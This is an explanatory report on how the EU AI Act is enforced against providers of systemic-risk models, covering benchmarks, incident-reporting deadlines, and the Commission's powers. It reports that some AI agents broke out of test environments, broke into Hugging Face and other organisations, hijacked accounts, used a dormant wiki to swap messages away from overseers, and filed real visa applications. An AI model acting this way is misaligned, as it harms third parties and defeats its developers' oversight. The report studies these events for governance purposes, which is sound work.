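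The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* dates the appointment of the panel's experts to June 2026, ten months after the providers' duties began. The panel first met in person on 23 November. By then it had contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The companies had to say in which cases models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

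The European Commission's account of the panel's work does not mention a qualified alert, and no announcement of one is easy to find elsewhere. The panel may have sent one privately, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts. If it has not sent one, that may be because the AI Office was already asking the companies about the incidents, which left the panel with less to warn it about. Publishing the date and subject of each alert, with sensitive details removed, would let people see whether the Commission responds to the panel's warnings.

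To get evidence, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider under Article 91, but the Commission decides whether to send the request. The AI Office has few testers of its own. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

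ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is another source of expertise. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"; Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September 2026 ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but gives no results or terms of access. It also reports that the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, so the public could not tell whether ENISA was testing the versions Europeans could use. A public agency has no product to sell and does not depend on providers' fees, so ENISA could be a more credible source than an evaluator whom the provider pays, provided that it publishes at least its main findings.

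### Tests that anyone can inspect

Researchers without special access can still test any publicly available model. They often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark is inexpensive to repeat, but its results provide little evidence about systemic risk unless its questions address that risk.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well popular benchmarks cover the model capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and BBQ, which tests social bias. They used a language model to sort the questions into the Code's categories and checked this method against a sample of 597 questions labelled by human experts.

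On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, and about 7% concerned everything else on the Code's list. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own. A company could therefore publish excellent scores on all six benchmarks without providing any evidence about some of the most serious dangers.

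The choice of benchmarks limits this finding. MMLU alone supplied 59% of the questions, and it was never meant to measure danger. Prandi and colleagues did not include SecureBio, a specialised biosecurity test, among their six benchmarks, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. Their result shows that a handful of famous benchmarks is a poor basis for a safety claim, but not that nobody tests for loss of control.

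The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index is meant to fill part of the gap. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) groups 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks that signatories must always assess. Test results for 18 models are on a website where users can trace each rating to the benchmarks behind it.

Models may have seen public benchmark questions during training, so the index excludes answers to the original wording. The researchers vary the wording, tone or framing of each question, or ask the model to reconsider. They also place the request in a simulated workplace, with invented documents and pressure to complete a task. Two language models grade the answers when a benchmark has no fixed answer or scoring rule. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. The paper's dashboard overview gives Anthropic 73.5 out of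 100, OpenAI 67.5, Google 50.9 and Mistral 17.9.

Users can switch from a model's average score to its worst-case score, which counts only the lowest score on each item. Scores then fall by 14 to 37 points. Some drop is inevitable because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average, but the size of the drop is still informative, since an attacker can keep rephrasing a question until one version works.

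Users can also choose how much a model's capability should count against it. The index combines a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, both out of 100, using a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

A powerful model might have a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, while a weaker one has scores of 60 and 20. If capability has no weight, the powerful model leads 80 to 60. At a weight of 0.5, the powerful model scores √(80 × (100 − 60)), or about 57, and the weaker model scores √(60 × (100 − 20)), or about 69. The weight alone reverses the ranking. A company that publishes a single overall safety score has already chosen a weight for capability, usually without telling the reader.

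The researchers checked parts of their own method. The two language models used for grading agreed with human graders about as often as the humans agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.82 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). A human reviewer found that 83% of the sampled rewrites preserved the original harm, while the rest tested something different. Rewrites of questions about manipulation were the least consistent. Another weakness is that the grading models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies at the top of the table. The models' agreement with human graders makes strong favouritism unlikely but does not rule out a slight bias.

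The index mostly measures how models respond to harmful requests, and Emmerson and colleagues do not present it as a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. It could not confirm the seven-point gain in the imagined test, because confirming it would require volunteers, a comparison group and access to a version of the model without safeguards. But a low worst-case score could give a journalist grounds to question a company that calls its model's safeguards robust.

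The researchers also asked 21 people to explore the website and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported, but the gap suggests that people who read published safety ratings may see that a company got a B+ without realizing how little of the risk the grade covers.

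## When a serious incident happens, who is told?

A model can pass its tests and still do harm once people use it. Harm can also occur while developers are testing a model, as in 2026, when several models broke into other organisations' systems. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The provider must also report to national authorities where appropriate, but the article does not mention informing the public or the victim.

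### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

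The definition of a serious incident refers to an AI system, but Article 55 puts the reporting duty on the provider of a model. This mismatch is a problem when another company builds the system. Suppose a software firm builds a hospital assistant on a systemic-risk model, and the assistant recommends a fatal dose. The malfunction occurs in the firm's product, and the model's provider may not hear of it unless the firm, the hospital or a journalist tells it. The mismatch matters less when a provider runs its own model as an agent, because the model and the software around it arguably form an AI system.

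It is also unclear how bad the harm must be to count as serious. The Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025, but A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that it is meant for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies assessing environmental harm under this guidance should consider how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it can be reversed. Providers of systemic-risk models could use these tests too, but they don't have to. The Commission issued a reporting template for these providers in November 2025.

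The four outcomes do not include cyberattacks. The Code sets a separate deadline for them, but under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's wording. A provider could therefore argue that a break-in is not a serious incident if it exposed no personal data and damaged nothing of value. This argument is weak for a signatory, since the Code explicitly names cyberattacks, but stronger for a company that has not signed.

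### What signatories must report, and when

The Code's safety chapter turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines (Measures 9.1 to 9.4, Future of Life Institute edition). Each deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
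| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must also report if it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model caused the harm. It can miss a deadline in exceptional circumstances, which the Code does not define.

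The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also states what the company has done and what it thinks the authorities should do. A company that lacks some of this information has to record the gap. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, sums up the duty as reporting what the company knows at the time.

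Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days afterwards and must contain a root cause analysis that covers which of the model's outputs led to the harm, which inputs produced them, and which safeguards failed. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

If a company learned on 1 November 2027 that its model had taken part in a serious cyberattack, its initial report would be due by 6 November and an update by 4 December. If it resolved the incident on 10 December, it would have until 8 February 2028 to send the final report. The AI Office might wait more than three months for a full explanation of the cause.

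The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's role, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. Measure 9.1 is meant to limit this problem by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and other outsiders about direct reporting channels "if available", but they don't have to open one.

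The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Under the Code, providers include data on near misses only as background in a report on a serious incident. If a model tried to shut down a power station and failed, the attempt alone would not trigger a reporting deadline.

Companies report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as applicable, to national authorities. These measures do not require them to inform the public, and the Code does not require them to inform the victim, though other laws may. The public might learn of an incident indirectly if it obliges the company to update its Model Report, because Measure 10.2 sometimes requires a public summary of the update, but that summary need not mention the incident.

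### The incidents of 2026

Four cases became public between July and September. The dates in the table come mainly from *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026); *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo); *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (The Next Web); and *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") (Euractiv).

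| What happened | When the provider knew | When the AI Office heard | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Unclear, but by 21 July at the latest | Before the incident became public, according to officials, who gave no date | 16 July (the breach) and 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
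| Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests | Unclear, but by 30 July at the latest | Before the incident became public, according to officials, who gave no date | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German-language wiki, for two months in the spring and used it to exchange messages | Weeks before it said anything publicly | The Commission confirms a report but not its date | Around the end of August, from outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
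| OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May | Unclear | No formal report; the AI Office knew of the case by 18 September | 11 September, from outside researchers |

The second column is the least satisfactory, although every deadline in the Code depends on it. On 22 July, when O'Brien (2026) covered the Hugging Face breach in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, OpenAI was still investigating what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) later reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. According to another later account, from 虎嗅网, safety experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during tests that month but let the training continue.

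This evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI reported the main breach late, because noticing odd behaviour in May doesn't mean it knew about the July break-in. The hijacked accounts may raise a separate problem. If hijacking them was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its agents were responsible.

The wiki case shows how poorly the deadlines fit some incidents. The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts, or about 300 a day, on a site nobody was using. They stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI called it misalignment, meaning that its models acted in ways nobody intended. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the Code sets no deadline for this kind of event. That seems right, unless taking over the site counts as a serious cybersecurity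 breach. The AI Office should still want to hear about it, because loss of human control is one of the four risks every signatory has to assess.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki, according to The Next Web, which cites Reuters. He would not give the date, which is the main thing an outsider would need to judge whether OpenAI had reported "without undue delay". Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. The Next Web's account is more reliable because it cites a named official who confirmed the filing, but the Commission could end the confusion by publishing the date.

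In the RubyGems case, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. The independent researchers who revealed it say that the agents tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI says that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. If OpenAI is right, there was probably no serious incident. If the researchers are right, the attempt might still be only a near miss, which the Code does not require companies to report separately. The missing report is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI broke the rules, and better evidence that the rules leave out events the AI Office needs to know about.

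Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly, since the Hugging Face breach, which it reported, is apparently the gravest of its known incidents. Anthropic has also had borderline cases. In October it disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real US State Department website instead of a practice copy. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. This episode does not fit easily under any of the Act's four outcomes, though an agent that mistakes a live government service for an exercise could do much more damage next time.

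*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report. The AI Office's questions support this. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in late November how many incidents there had been. If the reporting system worked well, the Commission would already have had that number.

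### Did the EU learn of the breach from a blog post?

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of the incidents "before they become public", as Foo reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also states that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office.

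The complaint therefore looks wrong if it refers to OpenAI's own announcement. But Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, five days before OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own, and the officials did not say which date they meant. If OpenAI contacted the AI Office on 19 July, for example, Benifei and the officials could both be right, because the EU could have first read about the attack on Hugging Face's website and still heard from OpenAI before OpenAI went public.

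Benifei's complaint is also justified more broadly, because neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to pass an incident report to the Parliament. Its members had to rely on the companies' announcements like everyone else. Two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the officials had an interest in showing that the system had worked. Their account may well be accurate, but nobody outside the Commission and the companies can check it without knowing the date of the notification.

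### Does the Act reach a model still under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have told the AI Office more than the law required. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. The duties in Article 55 apply to providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

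In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes from these provisions that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. He calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release, when a model's abilities are least understood. He argues that aviation handles this better because independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified ones.

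Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but they worry that future incidents may not be.

The mix of models involved is a good reason to accept both halves of that conclusion. Arnold and Llerena say the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one, and describe only the second as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI was its provider, and the exemption for activity before release no longer applied to it. The Code's glossary counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, which answers the possible objection that the tested version had some safeguards switched off and was not the version OpenAI sold. OpenAI therefore probably had to report at least GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach. This argument would not apply if the unreleased model had acted alone.

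Signatories might still have to report such a case under the Code, because Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. The argument for this duty is weaker if the company never intends to release the model, because the Code uses "model" in the Act's sense, which excludes pure research models.

Another argument concerns where the harm occurs. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that lawyers and legislators are unsure how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. The Act's definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, in which the company gathers data on how a system performs its intended purpose. An escape does not fit that description, so the wording favours the companies. But the law can leave laboratory work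 alone mainly because outsiders are not exposed to it, and that reason no longer applies once a model is inside another company's network, so the exemption's purpose favours the AI Office.

Companies also use unreleased models for their own work, including building the next model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) concludes that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 offers some support. Under that recital, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products may well be essential to them, and one that hijacks people's accounts affects their rights, whatever its developer intended. However, a recital cannot create a duty that the articles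 lack, and the company would still argue that it had never placed the model on the market.

The Hugging Face breach was probably reportable, but a similar breach by an unreleased research model alone probably would not be, unless a court put the Act's purpose ahead of its wording. No court has yet had to decide. OpenAI filed a report without saying publicly which obligation it was meeting. The AI Office has sent both companies formal requests for information, even though *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. Küsters asks the Commission to clarify, through the Code or guidance on Article 55, how companies should report incidents from tests before release. Guidance would help with the doubtful cases, but it cannot overrule Article 2(8), so only the legislators could close the gap for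 certain.

### Should the public see incident reports?

Outsiders have already contributed a good deal to what the AI Office knows. Independent researchers found the agents on DseWiki and RubyGems, and Hugging Face detected the attack on itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from such researchers, the AI companies, the victims and government evaluators. It adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with the rest of the industry. A rival running similar tests could therefore repeat OpenAI's mistakes even if the AI Office already had a full analysis of them.

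Publicity also leads to better questions. Arnold and Llerena write that after the Hugging Face breach, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors all examined the facts online. One question Arnold and Llerena asked in July was whether anyone had observed similar incidents earlier. Reports published in September of activity in May suggest that this was the right question. Hoefer similarly argues that people will deal with AI harms more easily if they share a factual record. At present, two news stories contradict each other even on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident.

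The main argument against publication is that companies will report less. They are the first to judge whether an incident is serious, and a company that expects press coverage has a reason to decide that it isn't. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, candid companies attract more scrutiny than secretive ones. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but customers and journalists may still treat it as one.

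Whether publication discourages a company from reporting an incident depends on the chance that somebody else will discover it. Suppose that a published report would cost the company €20 million in lost business, and that being caught hiding the incident would cost it €100 million in fines and lost business. Reporting is then cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. If the report stayed confidential and cost just €2 million to prepare, reporting would be cheaper at any chance above 2%. In this invented example, publication discourages companies from reporting incidents that outsiders have between a 2% and a 20% chance of finding. It makes little difference for an attack on a well-known company that keeps good records of its own network, because the attack would probably be discovered anyway. Heavier penalties for concealment also encourage reporting. If being caught cost €400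 million, a published report would be cheaper at any chance above 5%.

The fear of discouraging reports is a fairly weak reason to keep quiet about a serious incident that has harmed an outsider, because the report is compulsory and the victim may speak up anyway. It is a much better reason for caution about near misses inside a company's own laboratory, which nobody else is likely to see. GovAI wants companies to have to report near misses too. To encourage candid, early reports, it proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect a company from some of the consequences of what it admits.

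*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal as one of seven choices that shape any reporting system. A system meant mainly for learning can promise confidentiality and omit names, but one meant to hold companies to account has to identify them so that the public can judge them. The EU's system has to serve both goals. The AI Office could do this by publishing a summary of each serious incident that names the company, once the company has fixed the underlying weakness, and by combining near misses into anonymous statistics.

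Leaving out a company's name won't always hide its identity in an industry this small. If the AI Office reported that one provider's agents had taken over a dormant wiki, most specialists would guess the company within a day. Combined annual figures on near misses would protect companies better but would tell the public less about each one. For serious incidents, the AI Office could at least publish when the company became aware of its model's role and when its report arrived. These dates would show whether the company had met its deadline, without helping an attacker or a competitor.

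## What can the Commission do to a provider, and what has it done so far?

The Commission can respond to an incident or a doubtful safety claim by questioning the provider, testing the model, ordering changes, taking the model off the market or imposing a fine. Article 88 of the Act reserves these powers for the Commission and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can only ask the Commission to use these powers. Between 2 August 2026, when the powers took effect, and early December, the Commission sent out several rounds of questions but announced no formal evaluation, order or fine.

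### From conversation to recall

Suppose the AI Office doubts the imagined biological weapons test, in which 200 attempts per group were too few to show whether the model stayed within the company's ten-point limit. The office would normally begin with a "technical compliance dialogue", which is an informal exchange with the company. The Act does not mention these dialogues, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not enough. The AI Office has held such dialogues since 2025 and had few other tools until August 2026.

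If the provider's answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can send a formal request for information under Article 91. The request can cover the provider's documents and any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In the example, the AI Office could ask for each volunteer's results, and the company would risk a fine if it left out the unfavourable ones.

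Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 lets the office demand various kinds of access, including to the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the testers' activity, so that the provider cannot learn the test questions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers it regulates took effect.

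The AI Office can invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" at several points. Unlike a technical compliance dialogue, this has a legal basis in the Act. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk during talks about possible measures, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law. The company in the example might promise to repeat its test with 2,000 attempts per group and to release no stronger version until it had the results. If the company broke its promise, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

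Article 93 lets the Commission impose measures on a provider that makes no acceptable offer. The Commission can require the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Withdrawal stops new supply, while a recall is also meant to reach customers who already have the model. A provider can recall a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

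The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation of the model, so the AI Office's testing capacity is very important. Without an evaluation, the Commission can still accept a voluntary commitment. As worded, Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a recall, but the Commission would find it hard to defend such a drastic step without good evidence.

The July regulation lets the Commission act faster in emergencies. If there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, for example, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission could block a release in advance. But Articles 88 to 94 of the Act do not mention interim measures for models, so a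 provider might argue in court that the regulation goes further than the Act allows.

Under Article 94, providers have the procedural rights set out in the EU's general rules on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before taking it. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes.

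### How large a fine can be

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure. The maximum depends on the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

maximum fine = the higher of 3% × turnover and €15 million

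| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is therefore more than 3% of turnover. The company in the first row could be fined up to 7.5%. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

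Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failing to answer a request or refusing access. That figure seems to come from Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities and product certification bodies. Article 101 sets a single maximum for all the violations it covers. His comparisons with other EU laws are more useful. The maximum fine is 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and 4% under the EU's data protection law.

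A fine of 3% of annual turnover is less severe than it sounds, because it equals about eleven days of turnover. The calculation also uses the previous year's turnover, so the fine is a smaller share of current turnover for a company that is growing fast. If turnover rises from €10 billion to €30 billion, a fine in the second year cannot exceed €300 million, or 1% of that year's turnover.

A large provider may fear having to withdraw a model more than a fine. Suppose the company with a turnover of €40 billion makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, all of which depend on one model. Taking that model off the EU market for 55 days would cost it about €1.2 billion in sales, as much as the maximum fine, and a longer withdrawal would cost more.

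The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct. A request for information restarts the five years, up to an overall limit of ten, or longer if the provider takes the Commission to court.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. The date comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, and is consistent with press reports two days later that the Commission had first used its powers that week. In EU competition law, a "simple request" is the milder of two kinds. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, but it can fine a company for not answering only if it follows up with a binding decision. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices")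 describes a similar sequence, in which a company that ignores the first request gets another before it faces a fine. The wording of Article 101 would allow the Commission to be stricter.

The requests covered safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. The AI Office asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the summary of training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

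Reports differ on how many companies received which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a Commission spokesman as confirming that requests on safety, security and training went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv links the figure of more than 30 only to the questions about copyright. Mätzler mentions additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, so the most likely reading is that more than 30 companies heard from the AI Office but only a few had to answer questions about safety.

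Virkkunen would not say which companies those were. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. She said the AI Office had left out some providers because it had already been in very close dialogue with them in recent months.

At a press briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen, who takes the remarks from the news agency AFP, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in public in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was listing the Commission's legal powers and did not announce a plan to use them.

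On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) ("AI attacks") reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office sent formal requests because it found those documents insufficient.

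It is unclear whether these were new requests or part of the August round. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen mentioned requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, which closely match the August questions, but she named no company. dpa-AFX and Euronews reported that the incidents prompted the requests. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI and Anthropic were among the providers that received no request in August because the AI Office was already talking to them, and it then sent them formal requests when their voluntary answers fell short. This is a guess, but it would explain why the Commission was in close contact with both companies in the summer and making formal demands of them by the autumn.

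The latest known step came in November, when the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked about the number of incidents, the companies' response to them, and reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The last question matters beyond any single incident because, if developers can no longer follow what a model is doing, several of the safeguards they describe in their Model Reports will work less well.

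### How much of this the public can see

The AI Act does not require the Commission to publish its decisions about models, including fines. Under Article 101, the Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, about fines "as appropriate", but the article does not mention informing the public. By contrast, Article 80 of the Digital Services Act requires the Commission to publish its decisions on interim measures, binding commitments, infringements and fines.

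| Step | Known use since 2 August 2026 | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogues | Continuing, with unnamed providers | The Commission's website |
| August requests | More than 30 companies, all unnamed | Virkkunen and a spokesman, in answers to journalists |
| Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | At least two rounds | News reports, and later the Commission |
| Evaluations, commitments, measures and fines | None announced | Nothing to report |

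The Commission has become somewhat more open. In August it named no companies. By late November a spokesperson was describing its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission named both companies in its account of the scientific panel's second meeting. But the public still cannot tell whether other companies had to answer similar questions. Borak lists Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose models were involved in hacking incidents, and there are no reports on whether the Commission has asked Meta about them.

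One fair reason not to name the recipients of a request is that readers may take a question for an accusation. This reason is weaker when more than 30 companies receive requests in the same week, since a full list would single out nobody. News reports that name only two companies are harder on those two than a full list would be. The Commission could also publish the standard questions without revealing anything about a particular company. At present, the recipients and their lawyers can learn from the questions what the AI Office expects, while everyone else has to rely on a few remarks by Virkkunen.

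The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because the Commission may have begun no formal evaluation or may have begun one without announcing it. A dispute about access to Anthropic's Mythos model shows how little outsiders can tell. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that, before August, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to open Mythos to EU institutions. Regnier said then that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers took effect. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that the EU had gained access. Anthropic had offered access to ENISA by June, so the delay may have had practical causes. It is equally possible that the new powers sped up access, even if the Commission never formally used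 them.

### Is quiet dialogue a good way to enforce the law?

An informal conversation is quicker than a formal case. If the AI Office's specialists point out that 200 attempts per group are too few, the company can run a bigger test the next week. A formal case on the same point could take months and end in court, by which time the company might have replaced the model. Engineers may also speak more freely about a weakness if they don't expect a lawyer to quote them in a case about a fine. And because the science of testing these models is young, some disagreements will be in good faith, and a penalty would not resolve them.

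Dialogue also saves effort for an office with few staff, provided companies believe the office can also enforce the rules. The Commission's experience with online platforms offers some support for this. According to Christoph, it opened proceedings against X within months of the DSA's main duties taking effect in 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It imposed no fines in the first year, but he argues that platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission request information and publish preliminary findings. That argument depends on visible action, though, and other AI companies learn nothing from a private conversation with one of them.

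Informality also has legal drawbacks. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for misleading answers to a formal request under Article 91. The article does not mention misleading answers in a technical compliance dialogue, so a company takes a smaller risk by giving them there. The July regulation's list of actions that restart the five-year time limit for fines includes requests for information and invitations to a structured dialogue, but not technical compliance dialogues.

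Virkkunen's explanation of the August requests was that the AI Office spared some companies formal questions because it already talks to them often. This is sensible if the talks have produced full answers, but it also means that the companies closest to the regulator, probably the largest ones, may leave the thinnest formal record. Outsiders who worry about regulatory capture then can't tell whether a provider has satisfied the AI Office or has merely been friendly.

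If Euronews is right that OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents were insufficient, informal contact did not produce what the AI Office needed in the most serious cases so far. The AI Office then moved to formal requests, as it had said it would. This supports starting with dialogue and giving up on it quickly. It gives little reason to keep the outcome secret, since the Commission could talk frankly with a company and still publish a paragraph afterwards on what the company had agreed to change.

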